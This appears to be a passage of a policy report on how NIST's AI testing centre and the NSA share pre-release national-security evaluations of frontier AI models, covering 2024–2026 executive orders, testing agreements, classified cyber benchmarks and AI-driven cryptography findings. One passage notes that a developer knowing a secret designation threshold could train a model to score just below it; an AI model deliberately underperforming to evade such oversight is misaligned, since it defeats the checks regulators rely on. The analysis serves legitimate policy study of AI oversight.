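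Vanschoren would limit costs by reserving the most demanding tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. This partly undermines the case for a second trigger, because a model with modest general scores and a dangerous specialty could miss those tests unless its developer announced a high-risk use. A cheap screening test for each of the four risks, applied to every general-purpose model, would close most of this gap.

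## How civilian standards bodies work with security agencies

Civilian evaluators can't run every useful test of a dangerous ability, because some tests depend on secrets. To mark a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, an evaluator has to know the right answers, which are classified. A realistic hacking test may use software flaws that only an intelligence agency knows about. Security agencies can supply this knowledge, along with computers and buildings cleared for secret work. Civilian bodies supply test methods that outside researchers can examine. They also handle much of the contact with companies, which may find it easier to share an unreleased model with a standards institute than with an intelligence agency.

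US arrangements in 2024 were close to this pattern. Since June 2026, the NSA has had the deciding role in judging models' hacking abilities.

### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden divided the work in an October 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25. The memorandum made NIST's centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A White House fact sheet calls the institute the industry's "primary port of contact" in the government and says it will have easier ways to work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments.

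The institute had to seek companies' agreement to test at least two models for abilities that could threaten national security, including help with cyberattacks. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of models (DLA Piper, 2024). A company could therefore deal mainly with one civilian office, while the NSA ran the classified tests.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with NSPM-11, a memorandum that puts speed of adoption ahead of caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The first testing agreements with companies predated NSM-25, so they did not depend on it. The government's joint testing taskforce did depend on it, at least formally, because NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25.

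### The TRAINS taskforce

That taskforce is called TRAINS, for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute announced it on 20 November 2024, with itself in the chair. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
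- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund and carry out medical research

Members lend the taskforce their experts and technical equipment. Together they develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks, and test models for dangerous behavior. In a biology test, for example, NIH scientists might judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and the institute's staff might choose the sample of questions and calculate the margin of error. The taskforce also covers nuclear and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

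By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST does not name the new agencies or list the tests they have done together, so the growth is better evidence of interest than of results. NIST last updated its page on the taskforce on 4 May, a month before President Trump rescinded NSM-25, so the page doesn't cover any changes since then. As chair, the centre can organise joint work, but it has no power to make the NSA share what it knows.

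### Testing agreements with five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the instructions of the renamed centre, CAISI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

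The agreements let the centre test a company's models and work with its staff on research and good practice, but they do not give the government a veto. If evaluators find that a new model can write working attack code, they can tell the company, which may then add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. Officials were not blocking releases when the May agreements came out, but the reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

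The centre was unsettled even as its list of companies grew. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Press reports quote a release about the May agreements, but NIST's list of the centre's news has no entry for them.

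### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

In May, officials were planning to give the NSA a part in testing, and possibly to have it run the classified tests (Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)). That month, President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in competing with China. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the draft allowed the government 90 days with a model before release, while the version he signed on 2 June allowed 30. The signed version also added a clause ruling out compulsory licensing, although testing was voluntary in both.

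Section 3 of the order gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary programme for developers. The text published by the White House divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classified benchmark and designing the voluntary programme | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
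| Deciding that a model is a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials |
| Choosing trusted partners for early access | The government and the developer together | Nobody named |

The table lists NIST only once, as a body to consult about the benchmark and the programme. NIST has no named role in designating a model, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Under the 2024 memorandum, by contrast, NIST's centre was the industry's main contact for tests before release.

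The text does not make clear whether the agencies set the threshold for designation together or the director of the NSA sets it alone. It says the agencies are jointly to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took the threshold to be the agencies' joint responsibility (Budd, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the text as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Under Budd's reading, the Treasury or CISA could object to a threshold they thought too low, whereas under the federation's they could only advise.

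A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports often described this as 30 days before public release, an error that Just Security corrected. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March and uses the full period, trusted partners could get the model on 31 March, and the public might get it in May or never. The order sets no time limit between release to trusted partners and release to the public, and leaves unclear whether the government's own access ends after the 30 days.

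The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. It could also offer nothing, but it can't opt out of the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that the NSA decides on the designation with a benchmark the developer "can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disagreed would need some other legal ground to sue.

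Designation can also widen access to a model. Under section 2 of the order, CISA must help public bodies and small operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that is good at finding flaws is useful to the people who have to repair them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), which supports the programme, describes it as an "early look" at certain powerful models that makes the government more aware of security risks.

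### What the agencies delivered in August

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with companies, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The White House did not publish it, and companies that officials had not invited had to guess what it contained.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and fewer employees can access it. Officials from several agencies review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, because results for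 an early version may not apply to the finished product. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The main surprise was that the framework excludes open models, which the order itself does not mention. A developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is the government's only chance to find a problem in time. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", and the administration was treating restrictions on Chinese models as a separate matter. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Nextgov's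 *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that this raises the question of how the government will assess the security risks of these models.

NIST's centre tests Chinese open models once they are available. The new programme would not cover a model with strong hacking abilities if an American company planned to publish its weights, but the company could still offer the model to the centre under a testing agreement.

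No designation of a particular model appears to be public. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). By mid-October, the framework was still unpublished and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

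### How voluntary the programme is

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the controls a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the controls removed both models from public access.

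On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, the administration approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor.

The clause against licensing does not prevent this, because it only bars officials from using section 3 of the order to create a compulsory licence, and export controls are based on other laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that a company sees a voluntary request differently when the government is also its customer.

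"Licensing system" still overstates the law, because no statute requires a developer to get approval. OpenAI agreed to the delay, which lasted 12 days, and the think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request now has to consider that officials can restrict its product by other means, so its consent is less free than the order suggests.

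More recent reporting gives the critics some support. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", although he broadly approves of it. He doesn't name the models or give the officials' reasons, so the claim is hard to assess.

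### Whether the order stopped CAISI from publishing

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a dispute inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns. In a 26 June letter responding to the *Journal*'s report, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible.

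The order's text does not stop the centre from publishing, so any pause came from a separate instruction and was short or partial. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 gives its developer's market value as of 17 July (CAISI (2026)), and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both dates fall within the 60 days the order gave the agencies to carry out section 3. An assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

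Some critics missed this. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that the centre's results "are no longer being published", but he cited its July evaluation of Kimi K3 in the next paragraph (Khanna (2026)).

A narrower version of the complaint may be correct. All the evaluations NIST has published since June are of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment, for instance, reports that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. But the order can't be the whole explanation. Judging by NIST's list, the centre last published an evaluation of an unreleased American model when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It had chosen, or agreed, to keep most of its 40 evaluations private long before June 2026.

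The public therefore knows most about models that the June order doesn't cover, and least about those that it does.

### Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and companies on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would draw on the centre's expertise.

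Officials at the NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Anthropic's Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a civilian body, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This resembles the American plan of 2024 more than the order of 2026, because the company deals with one civilian body and the security agency gets what it needs through that body. The institute also publishes many of its results on hacking, which suggests that a civilian body can work closely with an intelligence agency and still publish.

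Britain has no equivalent of the covered frontier model, so nobody there has to defend a secret threshold. The institute depends on the goodwill of developers, the most important of which are American. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the American framework. According to Conner, it was also unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access to models that it now has by agreement.

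The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and under the EU treaties national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Act still covers a model that a company sells to the public, even if an army also uses it, so the AI Office keeps its usual powers over the provider.

The EU's AI Office has no intelligence agency of its own, and the AI Act gives it no right to the secrets of national ones. If French intelligence knew that a hostile government was using a new kind of attack, it could choose whether to tell the Office. If it didn't, the Office might test a model thoroughly for older attacks and miss the new one. ENISA, the EU's civilian cybersecurity agency, can advise on known threats, but it does not break codes or spy on foreign hackers.

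The AI Office has compulsory powers that American and British evaluators lack under their testing agreements, but its security knowledge is weak. The simplest remedy would be for a few member states with strong security services to write some of its tests and grade the results, without revealing why they chose those tasks.

### The NSA and AI research on cryptography

In cryptography, for example, civilian standards bodies and security agencies depend on each other. NIST publishes the encryption standards that banks, websites and civilian agencies use. The NSA tries to break other countries' codes and protect the US government's own.

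VandeHei reported that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google have told the NSA and NIST's centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them agreed.

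The June order doesn't provide for such a request. Section 3 concerns tests of models before release, not a company's internal research. Officials could ask, but VandeHei does not mention any legal power to require it.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the two companies explained their part in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

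In the statement, the companies defend the research. They don't mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. They also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

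The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, saying on 8 December that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' defence of their research would fit such a request, but they may only have been answering public calls for restrictions. The reports are well sourced, but no document or named witness has confirmed the request.

There are reasonable arguments for and against pausing this work. A stolen method for breaking encryption would be very hard to contain, and a pause would give users more time to replace vulnerable systems. But a pause by two or three American companies would help much less if a foreign laboratory was close behind, and it would leave defenders knowing less about future attacks. Limiting who can see the results, as the companies say they have done, addresses the risk of theft with fewer drawbacks than a pause.

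The partial disclosure also caused confusion. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. Some people online concluded that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, was broken and that banks had only days or weeks. Others confused the findings with separate papers by Anthropic on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. A list of unaffected systems might have calmed people, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

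### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some of a hacking benchmark's content has to be secret. ExploitBench can be public because its tasks use flaws that already have a patch. If the NSA used unpatched flaws, publishing the test would give attackers a list of flaws they could still exploit. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of models' training data. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, but a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn from it which attacks worry the United States most.

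Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the NSA can find an error in the results. Suppose the benchmark had 40 tasks and the NSA designated every model that solved at least half. A model that would solve 45 per cent of such tasks in the long run would still reach the threshold about 30 per cent of the time by luck. A careful agency would repeat the test or add tasks, and the NSA may well do so. But the developer can't check whether it does, and neither can Congress unless the agency tells it.

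Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get powerful models before their competitors do. An official could favor a friendly company, or an honest official could be accused of favoritism and be unable to disprove it.

Two older cases from cryptography show why outsiders are divided about trusting the NSA. In both, the agency knew something it didn't share, and for years outsiders couldn't tell whether this had made them safer. In the 1970s, the NSA helped shape the design of DES, an encryption standard for the US government, and critics suspected that it had planted a weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered a new kind of attack that DES resisted unusually well, because its designers had known of the attack and kept it secret. In 2006, NIST published a random-number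 generator that the NSA had supported. Researchers soon showed that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had put in such a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

The NSA could publish much of what outsiders would need to know about the AI benchmark without revealing any exploits, including the number of tasks, the general skills they cover, the margin of error and the number of models it has designated. It could also let a developer see its own model's score and ask for a second test.

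The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would catch technical mistakes but take some extra time. It would protect less well against pressure from senior officials, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

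### NIST or the NSA in the lead

The main argument for the NSA is its skill. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses and to deal with a sudden encryption crisis. This is probably right about encryption but exaggerated about testing models, since NIST's centre has completed dozens of evaluations and found ways to compare American and Chinese models. However, the centre has to work largely with published flaws and simulated networks, whereas the NSA knows how real attackers operate and which defences fail.

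The NSA also has conflicts of interest as a tester. It uses some of the models it judges. Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos even though the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic. Because the NSA spies on foreign networks, it may value a model's ability to break into them and may prefer that flaws the model finds stay unrepaired for a while. The requirement to consult CISA, whose job is defence, offers some protection, but CISA can't overrule the NSA's director on a designation.

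NIST publishes its methods, so companies, universities and foreign institutes can use them, and Budd argues that this openness helps the whole research community. NIST also covers biology, chemistry and other subjects on which the NSA has no special knowledge. But it has no power over companies or other agencies, and its centre has limited independence because it also represents American interests abroad.

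Recent decisions have favored security agencies over civilian bodies. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chaired the first official meeting of a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, is to build a system through which companies report break-ins, hacks and failures of safeguards, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A civilian body could have run that system, and companies might have reported embarrassing failures to it more readily.

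The 2024 division of work was better for most purposes. The NSA should write and run the classified cyber tests, because no one else can do it as well. NIST could set the statistical rules for those tests, have cleared staff check that the NSA follows them, and publish what is safe to publish. It could also keep the lead on biology, chemistry and general ability, where more of the work can be open. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It could make this change without a new law, because the NSA's current role in designating models comes from an executive order.
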